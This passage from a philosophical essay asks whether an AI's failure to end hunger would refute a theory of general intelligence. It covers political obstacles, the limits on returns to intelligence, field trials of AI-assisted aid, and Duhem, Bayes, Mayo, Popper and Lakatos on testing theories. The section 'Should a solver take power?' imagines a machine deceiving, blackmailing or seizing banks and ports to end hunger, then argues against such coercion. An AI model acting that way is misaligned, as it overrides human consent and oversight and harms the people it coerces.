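Robert Sternberg, a psychologist who studies intelligence, makes a complaint about people similar to the critic's complaint about machines. Sternberg (2018), in *The Emerging Role of Intelligence in the World of the Future*, points out that average performance on IQ tests rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet air pollution, climate change and income inequality are as threatening as ever. In his view, IQ isn't enough to solve serious problems when people's interests differ. Sternberg, Conway and Halpern (2022), in *How Intelligence Can Be a Solution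 to Consequential World Problems*, call higher IQs "largely powerless" against such problems and suggest that they may have contributed to them.

Sternberg has a theory of how this could happen. People have limited attention and working memory, and schools and standardised tests reward them for analysis and memorisation. As a result, they put less effort into thinking creatively, dealing with practical situations, and wisdom, by which he means using their abilities for a common good. If he is right, a society could raise its IQ and become worse at solving its problems. He says these views go beyond what the research directly supports.

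The 30-point rise in IQ scores is weaker evidence than it seems. We don't know what the world would have been like without it, and hunger isn't one of Sternberg's examples. In poorer countries, the undernourished share of the population fell considerably between the 1970s and the 2010s. Nobody knows how much of that was due to better reasoning, but the word "powerless" is hard to justify. It is also unclear what the extra points measure. According to Sternberg and colleagues, James Flynn, who discovered the rise, thought it came from the increasing complexity of the world. If so, people might have become better at the abstract puzzles used in tests without improving as much at negotiation.

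Sternberg's theory doesn't really support the claim that hunger is no test of intelligence. He objects to a narrow idea of intelligence, and his own includes practical skill and wisdom. If governments fail to feed people because they lack those, then they lack intelligence by his definition. A machine that excelled at analysis but was hopeless with people would be missing part of what he thinks intelligence is, so its failure to end hunger might be evidence about its intelligence.

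### Not knowing how to persuade

Readers of the physicist David Deutsch have a more general answer to the political reply. The Wolf Report's *David Deutsch*, an essay by one such reader, starts from Deutsch's principle that any problem can be solved with the right knowledge unless the laws of nature forbid a solution. Its main example is climate change. No law of nature prevents us from removing carbon dioxide from the air, but we don't know how to do it cheaply.

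The essay considers the objection that climate change is also a political problem, because somebody has to convince people to act. It answers that we fail to convince them because "we don't know how", which is another gap in our knowledge. People once thought that angry gods caused the weather, and most have changed their minds, so persuasion is possible in principle.

The same argument applies to hunger. No law of nature requires anybody to go hungry. If voters won't pay for food aid, perhaps nobody has found an argument that would persuade them, or a way of giving aid that they would trust. If officials steal grain, perhaps nobody has designed a system that makes stealing it difficult. Anyone who calls her machine a general problem solver can't exclude these problems just because they are political, since a solver that could only deal with machinery and crops would not be very general.

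We think this defeats the political reply as it stands. Some people are much better than others at negotiating, campaigning and designing institutions, and much of that skill depends on knowledge and on understanding other people. A very capable general intelligence should be able to make some progress on political problems.

But it doesn't follow that a machine would end hunger, partly because the principle sets no time limit. The Wolf Report acknowledges that we don't know how long it will take to get the knowledge, or to solve the problem once we have it. The critic's argument works only if the machine would have succeeded by now.

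Not every refusal results from ignorance. Suppose that a general surrounds a town and stops the food trucks to starve its people into surrender. He already knows what the siege will do to them, and there may be no true statement that would change his mind. A follower of Deutsch could reply that we then need to know how to make sieges fail, for example by dropping food from aircraft or cutting off the general's income. That may be right, but the solver would then have to overpower or outmanoeuvre someone, which takes aircraft or influence over banks as well as knowledge.

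The principle also becomes empty if we count every failure as a lack of knowledge, including a failure to obtain money, soldiers or votes. "Hunger persists because we lack knowledge" would then be true whatever happened, and it wouldn't show that a more intelligent machine would find the missing knowledge or that anybody would let the machine use it. To make a testable claim, the theorist should name a political task. She might predict that donors who discuss an appeal with her machine will give 20 per cent more than donors who discuss it with an experienced fundraiser, and that they will still be glad they gave a year later.

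The last condition is there because a method of persuasion that worked on everyone, whatever their reasons for disagreeing, would be alarming, since it would work just as well for someone who wanted to cause a famine.

### Does intelligence bring power?

In a 2017 essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, François Chollet argued that exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, bring proportionally exceptional power over one's circumstances. If it did, he wrote, people with extremely high IQs would be solving the world's great problems and controlling their surroundings to an extraordinary degree, but they aren't. He thought a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about as much today as a smart person does. In his view, our environment is what holds us back, and most of our problem-solving ability is in our books, tools and institutions, not in our heads. Two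 years later, he proposed measuring intelligence by efficiency in acquiring skills.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about smarter-than-human AI since the 1990s, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). His main objection is that people are very similar compared with the range of possible minds, so we can learn little about a machine's limits from those of the cleverest person. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who noticed that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets could conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, which in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human, whereas no person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone.

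Both examples show that Chollet's inference is unsafe, but neither is much like ending hunger. AlphaGo Zero needed nobody's permission to make a move, and it could play millions of games against itself without hurting anyone. The comparison with chimpanzees is more troubling, since humans have enormous power over chimpanzees but didn't get it by persuading them. If a machine had that kind of power over us, we would have little reason to expect it to use that power to feed us.

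Humans also took a long time to become so powerful. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems using things like tools. A clever person ten thousand years ago had no plough, written records or grain ships. This supports Chollet's point about tools and institutions, but a machine could start with the ones we already have, so it would not necessarily need another ten thousand years.

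MIRI's reply also describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds often combine badly, partly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. The governments and agencies that deal with hunger presumably waste a lot of ability in this way too, so a machine that helped them coordinate could achieve something even if it had no power of its own.

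But great intelligence can also make an adviser harder to follow. Yudkowsky remarks that someone in 1517 could not have recognised the design of a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody knew the physics behind it. Similarly, a minister with a far cleverer adviser might be unable to tell a brilliant plan he didn't understand from a bad one, and he could reasonably refuse both.

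Seventeen years earlier, Yudkowsky (2000) had discussed hunger itself in *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, while answering a question about how to do the most good with a billion dollars in five years. He wrote that the dictatorial government that created a famine will confiscate food parcels sent to the starving country. He agrees with the political reply on this, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that the world needs greater intelligence, and he would have spent as much of the money as possible on building AI. He thought that a machine smarter than us would "almost certainly" succeed where people had failed, just as an adult may solve a problem that a thousand children have failed to solve.

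This is probably the most direct statement of premise 2 by an AI researcher, but the analogy doesn't establish it. An adult can do a child's sum alone, but ending hunger requires other people's cooperation, and an adult who needs a thousand children to cooperate may not succeed. Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about ordinary aid when he wrote that "You can't make hunger go away by giving people food", or make poverty go away by giving them money. He may be right that aid can't end hunger everywhere and permanently, but gifts of money can certainly make particular people less hungry.

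### Should a solver take power?

If an adviser without power can't end hunger, we might expect a truly intelligent one to gain power. A machine could earn money by trading or inventing things and use it to pay for its plan, or it could win people over with honest arguments. It could also deceive people, blackmail them, or take control of a country's banks and ports.

A critic who says that a general problem solver *can* end hunger has to say which of these she means. If she includes all of them, premise 2 becomes more plausible, because a machine able to seize the world's grain and distribute it by force might end hunger for a while. But hardly anyone would want to run that test. If a machine could do this but didn't, because its designers had taught it to respect the law, its record on hunger would look the same as that of a machine that couldn't. So in this case we can't infer a lack of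 ability from a lack of results, and doing so would penalize the machine for respecting the law.

More power would probably not end hunger either. In the late 1950s the Chinese government had nearly complete control over land, labour and grain, and used it in the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collective farming and rapid industrialisation. Local officials were afraid to report bad harvests, so they inflated their figures. The state took grain that the villages needed, and by most estimates tens of millions of people died. A cleverer planner might have noticed that the figures were impossible, but even a very clever planner will get bad information if nobody dares to contradict it, and nobody can stop it when it makes a mistake.

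For these reasons, a solver should be expected to earn and persuade, and should not be allowed to deceive or coerce. This makes the task considerably harder, and it means that other people can always say no. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about the people who will control such machines. He writes that AI is about to give humanity almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to use it.

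### What limits the returns

Chollet and Yudkowsky argue about whether intelligence brings power in general. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks a more useful question, which is how much being smarter helps with a *particular* task, and how soon. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots won't help much. Similarly, extra intelligence doesn't help much when something else is in short supply. He lists five things that can limit its returns, and we can apply each of them to hunger:

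- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments take time, however clever the experimenter. A plant breeder may have to wait a whole season to see whether a new variety of millet survives a drought.
- **The need for data.** Intelligence can't fully replace missing facts, and some of the hungriest places have hardly any figures on food.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Weather is like this, and wars may be.
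- **Constraints from humans.** Many things are impossible without breaking laws or harming people, and Amodei says that an AI with the right values wouldn't want to do them. Governments and habits are also slow to change.
- **Physical laws.** These matter least here, since the world already grows enough food.

An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth matters so much. Suppose that 10,000 hungry families are spread evenly across a district's villages. The adviser's plan would feed 80 per cent of them if the government carried it out everywhere, but the government carries it out in only a tenth of the villages. The plan then feeds 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 800 families. A perfect plan carried out in the same villages would feed 1,000, only 200 more. If the government instead carried out the adviser's plan in half of the villages, it would feed 4,000.

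Someone who thinks hunger is purely political will say that intelligence can change only the first percentage. A reader of Deutsch will say it can also change the second, for example by finding out why officials in the other villages refused. Amodei's view is somewhere in between. He expects other factors to limit the effect of intelligence at first, but expects intelligence to overcome many of them over time. It might, for example, help improve the clinical trial system within ethical limits.

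He is more cautious about poverty than about biology. He thinks intelligence helps greatly with inventing technology but less with improving an economy, which involves many human constraints and is intrinsically complex. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and doesn't think governments should hand their economic policy over to one even if it could. In his dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, with half the growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, an economy would be about six times as large after ten years. He presents this as a goal that would take deliberate effort, not as the default outcome.

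Amodei also fears that the people least able to make good decisions might refuse the technologies that would help them decide better, and so keep falling further behind. If farmers distrust a machine's advice, improving the advice won't help them. They would first have to trust the machine, and they might have good reasons not to.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in its capabilities. They contrast their position with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will easily overcome human and organisational obstacles, and cite Amodei's essay as an example of such predictions by AI executives. That seems a little unfair, given his list of obstacles, but he does expect them to give way much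 faster than Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed the world over decades, as people rebuilt factories and offices around them.

On either view, an extremely intelligent machine could exist for several years before hunger fell much. The two views differ on whether to expect a large effect after five or ten years or only after several decades.

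### Cash in Togo and rain in India

The best-known test of AI in this area took place in Togo during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens through their mobile phones, in a programme called Novissi, but had no up-to-date register of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government found them. Software estimated the wealth of each area from satellite images and other data, and the programme concentrated on the 100 poorest cantons (small rural districts). The researchers then surveyed several thousand phone users about their living conditions and trained a model to recognise signs of poverty in their phone records. The model then estimated the poverty of everyone else in those cantons who used a phone, and the poorest received the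 money.

The researchers tested the method on people whose living standards they knew from surveys, comparing whom it would have chosen with whom other methods would have chosen. They focused on exclusion errors, where a method leaves out someone poor enough to qualify. The phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the geographical methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It made 9 to 35 per cent more errors than methods that rely on a complete register of households, but Togo had no such register. It also couldn't identify anyone without a phone.

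The program had the opportunity that our adviser lacks. The government had decided to pay, donors had provided money, and people could receive it by phone. In those conditions, fairly narrow software helped the money quickly reach people who needed it, though its list of names could not have fed anyone without that money.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), a later experiment by the same team, compared people randomly chosen to receive cash payments with people who were not. In surveys, the recipients reported better food security and mental health, which is direct evidence against the claim that giving people money achieves nothing. The researchers could not detect this improvement by applying machine learning to phone records, although similar methods had distinguished richer people from poorer ones quite well. Software could therefore help decide who should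 get the money, but finding out whether recipients were eating better still required surveys.

In a more recent and much larger example, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages in 2025 to about 38 million farmers in parts of 13 states, with AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would arrive. A farmer who sows too early can lose her seed to a dry spell. In follow-up phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their plans because of the forecasts, mostly by preparing the land or sowing at a different time. The surveys had no comparison group and covered self-reported decisions, not harvests or meals. Still, advice alone apparently influenced many farmers. It needed no new law, and the farmers already had land and seed.

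Advice can also do harm. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a WhatsApp adviser based on the language model GPT-4, and gave the others an ordinary business guide. On average the adviser made no difference to revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained more than 15 per cent from it, but those who were struggling did nearly 10 per cent worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models, so a new trial might turn out better. But the result is a reason not to assume that clever advice helps the poorest most, even when they are free to act on it.

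### Theorems and famines

In 2026 AI did much more impressive things in mathematics. One result concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you put some number of points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Four points allow at most five such pairs, which you get by joining two equilateral triangles along one side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

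The other result, VP ≠ VNP, is about how hard it is to calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers. If the table has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its permanent is ad + bc, and its determinant is ad − bc. Larger tables have longer formulas of the same kind. For a table with 20 rows, either formula has more than two billion billion terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand multiplications. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that it has none on 23 November 2026, with versions that a program can check line by line.

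After these results, the theorist can no longer say that hunger persists because machines are still rather stupid. The critic could also ask why systems that can solve problems mathematicians couldn't solve for decades have done so little about hunger, which kills people every day.

Part of the answer is that a proof doesn't need anybody's cooperation. "Solving" hunger can mean finding a plan, getting people to adopt it, or ending hunger. Mathematics has almost no such distinction, because a correct proof, like the one OpenAI's model found, solves the problem whether or not anyone likes the answer.

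Machines may also improve more slowly at work on hunger than at mathematics, because the results are harder to check. A program can check a proof in seconds or minutes, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the ones that work. A food policy may take a year to show results, and even then nobody can be sure whether the policy or the rain caused them.

That possibility gives the critic some support. A machine that is brilliant at proofs but mediocre at negotiation may lack some of the intelligence needed to end hunger, as well as the money and the authority, so it would be wrong to blame politics alone for its failure. But the latest UN figures on hunger are for 2025, before either proof existed, so they don't show what machines this capable would achieve if a government gave them a budget and followed their advice.

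## What failing to end hunger would show about a theory

No theory of intelligence implies by itself that anybody will have enough to eat. Suppose that a government gave a budget to a machine built on such a theory and followed its advice, and that people were still hungry ten years later. The critic would say that the theory was false. Her argument has a valid form, but it relies on the doubtful premise that a true theory would have led to a machine that ended hunger.

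### What else has to go right

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics on its own. A physicist has to assume many other things to derive a prediction from it and to interpret her instruments' readings. If the prediction fails, she learns that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which.

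Newton, for example, thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles. Together with his assumptions about how water and glass attract them, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Some physicists concluded that light could not consist of projectiles, but Duhem thought this was rash. Foucault had shown that at least one part of Newton's system was wrong, and the mistake might have been in the assumptions about attraction. Duhem believed that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

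An AGI theory needs at least seven auxiliary assumptions before it implies that hunger will end:

1. The program is a correct implementation of the theory.
2. It has enough computing power.
3. It has enough data, including data about the places where people are hungriest.
4. It has enough time to learn and to act.
5. Somebody pays for what it recommends.
6. The machine, or somebody who follows its advice, has the authority to act.
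7. It has the aim of ending hunger.

If hunger continues, then either the theory or at least one of these seven assumptions is false. Duhem allowed that a physicist may blame the hypothesis she set out to refute, but her conclusion is only as reliable as her confidence in her other assumptions. The critic can't have that confidence about today's machines, because nobody has given any of them the money or authority to end world hunger.

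In the imagined case she is better placed, since the government supplied both. She may even be better placed than Duhem's physicist. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from symptoms because he can't take the patient apart as a watchmaker can a watch. Some parts of an AI project can be checked separately. Auditors can check whether the money arrived, and engineers can run the same program on a computer ten times as powerful. If all seven assumptions held and people were still hungry, a theorist who had said that these seven were enough would have to give up her theory.

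Duhem also distinguished experiments that test a theory from those that merely apply it. Someone who measures a battery's voltage to see whether it will light a bulb is applying physics, and if the bulb stays dark he will check the wiring before he doubts the physics. An attempt to end hunger would also be an application. The people in charge would rightly use whatever worked, including methods that had nothing to do with the theory, because feeding people matters more than testing a theory. That would make it harder to tell whether the theory was true.

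### How much a failure should change our minds

A failure can count against a theory without refuting it. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it counts, with invented numbers as an illustration.

Suppose you think a theory has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, a machine built on it has a 2 per cent chance of ending hunger within ten years. You would get roughly this figure by giving each of the seven assumptions a 57 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold, since 0.57^7 is about 0.02. If the theory is false, the chance is 0.1 per cent rather than zero, because engineers might build a machine that works for reasons the theory gets wrong.

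If hunger continues, the calculation is:

- Theory true and hunger continues: 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098
- Theory false and hunger continues: 0.90 × 0.999 = 0.8991
- New credence: 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.8991) = 0.098, or about 9.8 per cent

If hunger ends, it is:

- Theory true and hunger ends: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002
- Theory false and hunger ends: 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- New credence: 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0009) = 0.69, or about 69 per cent

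The critic is therefore right that ending hunger would be excellent evidence for a theory. But failing to end it lowers your credence in the theory by only a fifth of a percentage point, because you expected hunger to continue whether or not the theory was true. The failure refutes the theory *combined with* all seven assumptions, but your prior credence in that combination was only 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent.

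Repeated failures would add up as evidence against the theory, but slowly. With these numbers, it would take about 36 independent failures to halve the odds that the theory is true. Real failures are also unlikely to be independent. If donors refuse to pay for one machine's plan, for example, they will probably refuse to pay for the next one's.

Failure would count much more heavily against the theory if its backers had committed it to an 80 per cent chance of success. The first line of the calculation would then be 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and failure would lower your credence to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8991), or about 2.2 per cent. But the backers would need to be about 97 per cent sure of each of the seven assumptions to justify that commitment, so they would be vouching for donors and governments as well as for a theory of intelligence.

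A company head's promise to end hunger makes failure count against a theory only if the theory supports that promise. But a theorist who says that *her theory* makes success 80 per cent likely can't lower that figure to 2 per cent after the machine fails.

A much less ambitious test can be more informative. Suppose that a machine built on the theory would pass the test 90 per cent of the time if the theory were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. If the machine fails, your credence in the theory falls from 10 per cent to 0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2 per cent.

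| Test | Chance of success if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Credence after failure | Credence after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending hunger | 2% | 0.1% | 9.8% | 69% |
| Ending hunger, after an 80 per cent commitment | 80% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 99% |
| Smaller test | 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |

Failing the smaller test is stronger evidence against a theory than failing the hunger test, even after the commitment. But passing the smaller test gives a theory less support, so a theorist with a good theory might want to take both.

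Some people would reject these calculations altogether. According to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, it is a mistake to give an idea a probability, because nobody can know whether or how someone will refute it later. But critical rationalists do accept probabilities for events, so they can still compare the 98 per cent chance that hunger continues if the theory is true with the 99.9 per cent chance if it is false. Our argument depends much more on how close these two figures are than on the 10 per cent we started with.

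### Is hunger a severe test?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2022), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, reaches a similar result without giving theories probabilities. Her minimal requirement is that we have no evidence for a claim if we have done nothing to rule out ways it could be false. If a method was practically guaranteed to produce data that agree with the claim even if it is false, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defines a stronger standard, the severe test, which a hypothesis passes if it agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed if it were false.

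*Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) gives the example of a maths exam, which is a severe test of the claim that a student is very good at maths if hardly anyone else could get such a high score. An exam could be so difficult that only one in fifty excellent mathematicians would pass it, and one in a thousand other people. Passing it would be impressive, but failing it wouldn't show that a student was bad at maths.

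World hunger, like this exam, is a very severe test of the claim that an AGI theory is true, since with our numbers a false theory would fail it 999 times out of 1,000. But the critic claims that the theory is *false*, and Mayo's requirement applies to that claim too. Continuing hunger is consistent with the critic's claim, but there was a 98 per cent chance of it even if the theory was true. By Mayo's standard, then, the critic has bad evidence and no test. Mayo's blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) explains that severity belongs to a particular claim tested with particular data, so the same test can be severe for the theorist's claim and useless for the critic's.

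The requirement counts just as much against careless defenders. Mayo's post describes a drug company that, after disappointing results, tells its analysts to search subgroups of patients until they find one that seems to benefit. A defender of an AGI theory could do something similar. Suppose her machine advises twenty districts, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a sharp fall in hunger for some unrelated reason, such as good rain. The chance of a sharp fall in at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If she reports only that district, she is probably reporting the effect of rain or some other unrelated cause, not of the machine's advice.

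*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo's account includes no general way to work out how probable a result would be if the hypothesis were false. For an AGI theory, "false" might mean that a slightly different theory is true and the machine works nearly as well, or that the whole approach is hopeless. Our 0.1 per cent is supposed to be an average over all such possibilities, and nobody knows how to calculate it. The problem is easier if the theorist names a particular rival theory, since we can then ask what that rival predicts.

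One objection to Mayo's practice of testing a large theory through many smaller claims is that the more claims have to pass, the less likely they all are to pass. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) cites critics who make this point. If a theory of intelligence has ten independent parts, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent. This is true, but it applies to any theory that makes many claims. Testing the parts separately at least shows us which of them failed, whereas failing to end world hunger would show us only that something had failed.

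### How to keep a theory safe

A theorist can abuse all of this. If a machine fails, she can always blame an auxiliary assumption or say that the machine will learn eventually, so that nothing counts against her theory.

Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, admitted that no one can conclusively disprove a theory. Its defenders can always say that the experiment was unreliable, or that the discrepancies will disappear "with the advance of our understanding". In a passage quoted in *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered* (2013), he says they can also add an assumption to save the theory, change a definition, or refuse to accept the result. An AGI theorist would be changing a definition if, after her machine failed to reduce hunger, she announced that "general" had never covered social problems.

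Logic can't prevent such moves, so Popper proposed a rule that scientists should never use a procedure that protects a statement from falsification. Forrester (2017), in *Popper vs Conventionalism*, quotes a further rule that if somebody has rescued a system in this way, we should test it again. On this view, a theorist may say that her machine needed more data, as long as she then gets the data and tries again.

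Imre Lakatos, who began as a follower of Popper, thought Popper was too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought we should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a *hard core* of central claims that its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they change the auxiliary assumptions around this core, which form a *protective belt*.

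Astronomers were right to keep Copernicus's theory for centuries while one of its predictions went unconfirmed. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and nobody detected the shift until 1838. His followers could say that the stars were too far away for existing instruments to show it. Better telescopes showed that this was true, though it sounds like an excuse. An AGI theorist who asks for patience can fairly cite this case. However, astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves long before 1838, because the research programme had succeeded in other ways.

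Lakatos therefore called a programme progressive if each new theory in it makes new, surprising predictions and some of them come true. A programme that makes no new predictions, or only false ones, is degenerating. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and it came back on schedule after his death. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would get poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, Marxists came up with explanations.

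Suppose a machine built on an AGI theory fails to predict which districts will run short of food, and the theorist says it lacked market prices. She adds them, and her revised theory makes the unexpected prediction that districts with only one road will run short first, even after good harvests. If they do, her programme is progressive, even though she changed an assumption to save the theory. If she blames missing prices one year, computing power the next and the ministry the year after, and never predicts anything new, the programme is degenerating.

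Lakatos didn't say how long a degenerating programme may continue. Duhem thought scientists had to rely on good sense to decide when to abandon a theory. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had repeatedly patched up Newton's theory of light, gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic didn't force him to. Duhem warned that vanity delays such decisions by making people too indulgent towards their own systems. A theorist with a career or company to protect is under at least as much pressure to delay, so she would do better to set a deadline for giving up the theory before she knows the result.

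### First steps

Someone who keeps postponing success can still point to progress. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) collects examples of systems that people have described as steps towards general AI, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. It assumes that AI research has always been moving along a single line towards real AI, so any improvement, however small, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

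Dreyfus took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Foundations of scientific research* (2012) reproduces Bar-Hillel's response to a paper in which John McCarthy proposed to give programs common sense, using the example of working out how to get from a desk to an airport. Bar-Hillel thought the gap between the proposal and its execution was enormous, even in such a simple case. He said it would take much more to persuade him that "even the first step in bridging this gap" had already been taken.

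It would be the same mistake to call the software that chose recipients of emergency cash in Togo a first step towards ending hunger. The software was useful, but better versions would only choose recipients more accurately. They wouldn't increase donations or stop an army from besieging a town, so we have no reason to think that enough such steps would end hunger.

Some first steps towards general intelligence do lead to further progress. GPT-3's successors write software and prove theorems, so calling it a first step looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2021. Deep Blue's chess-playing methods led to nothing comparable. We couldn't have predicted this difference from how impressive each system was at the time. It would have been more useful to ask the people who spoke of a first step what the second would be and when they expected it.

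### Theories without programs

Some AGI theories have no working program, so there is no machine built on them that could fail. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* defends one such theory. The paper acknowledges that critical rationalists can't yet formalise concepts such as "idea", "explanation" and "criticism", let alone their whole view, but says it is "too early for formalization". According to the paper, they will one day understand these concepts well enough to write the code, which should be relatively easy. Until then, it argues, the lack of a formal version is no sign that the view is false or lacks rigour.

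"Too early" can be a fair reply when a theory is still being developed. Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection decades before anyone gave it a mathematical form, and biologists could test it before then. But someone with an empty theory could also say "too early", and could keep saying it forever. We need to know whether the theory has consequences that we can check in the meantime.

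Popper described four ways to test a theory, and none of them requires a program. We can check whether its conclusions are consistent with one another, whether it has empirical content, whether it would be an advance over other theories, and whether its predictions match what happens.

*The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020) describes an AGI theory based on Popper's ideas, in which a mind works out what its ideas imply and looks for contradictions. For example, you can't consistently believe that your cat is calico, that all calico cats are female and that your cat is male. The mind solves this problem by discarding at least one of the ideas it started from, and perhaps guessing new ones.

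The author noticed that this made thinking too easy, because a mind could remove any contradiction by throwing an idea away. On that account, astronomers would have dropped Newton's theory when they found that Mercury wasn't moving as it predicted, but they kept it for decades, until Einstein had a better one. The author could therefore find out, without writing any code, that the first version implied something false about astronomers. The next version added "requirements", which are things the mind wants its ideas to explain, so that it has a reason to keep a useful theory until it finds a replacement. The author says that the account of requirements isn't yet detailed enough to program and doesn't explain where requirements come from or how a mind could criticise them.

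A theory without a program can also make predictions about other people's programs. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, apply the views of Popper and David Deutsch to current AI. They report Deutsch's view that AGI first requires a philosophical breakthrough that explains how people form and criticise explanations. If he is right, no amount of progress in AI without that breakthrough should lead to anything resembling human creativity.

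This is a real prediction, but recent evidence counts against it. Nobody has made the breakthrough, yet in 2026 AI models disproved Erdős's conjecture and proved that VP ≠ VNP. If people had done this, we would call it creative. Critical rationalists could reply that a proof doesn't explain anything in the world. That is partly fair, since Velthoven and Marcus were writing about *scientific* explanations, but critical rationalists should then say in advance what a language model would have to explain to change their minds. If they decide that an explanation doesn't count only after a model has produced it, they will be shielding their theory from refutation, which Popper told scientists not to do.

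### What a theorist owes her critics

A theorist can answer the charge that her theory is empty without predicting the end of hunger, but she should state the resources and the date, and predict something that rival theories do not. Suppose that, if her theory is true, her machine has a 90 per cent chance of halving the errors in forecasts of food shortages. If rival theories give the same chance, someone who was 10 per cent confident in her theory before the test should still be 10 per cent confident afterwards, whether or not the machine succeeds.

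Popper recommended looking for predictions that the current theory contradicts. Einstein's theory implied that two stars would appear a different distance apart when the Sun was near them in the sky, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. According to Lakatos, nobody before Einstein had thought to make this observation. An AGI theorist might similarly predict that a machine that has studied fifty food crises using her method will forecast the next one better than a language model that has read a thousand times as much about food. Someone who thinks learning depends mainly on the amount of text will expect the opposite, so at least one of them will be wrong.

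She should also say in advance which auxiliary assumptions she accepts. If she agrees before the trial that the computer is powerful enough, the data are good enough and the program is a fair version of her theory, a critic can insist that she treat a failure as a failure of her theory. Duhem's point still holds, because one of those assumptions could be wrong.

People disagree about how much it matters to state a prediction in advance. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* argues that doing so doesn't help us judge severity in Popper's sense. Mayo herself notes that choosing a hypothesis beforehand doesn't guarantee against bias, and that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it severely. We think stating predictions in advance matters for AGI theories because they depend on so many assumptions, and a theorist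 who can choose among seven excuses afterwards will nearly always find one that fits.

Critics of a theory should also explain why it fails. Dreyfus made this point in a letter to The New York Review of Books about a fellow sceptic who wanted Britain to stop funding AI research. The sceptic had argued mainly that optimists had always been wrong before, and Dreyfus thought this left him open to the reply that better programs might soon succeed. In his own book, Dreyfus had tried to explain why AI had failed exactly where it did, and he thought the main obstacle was common sense. Today's language models answer many everyday questions that earlier programs could not, which counts against his explanation, but it could at least be tested.

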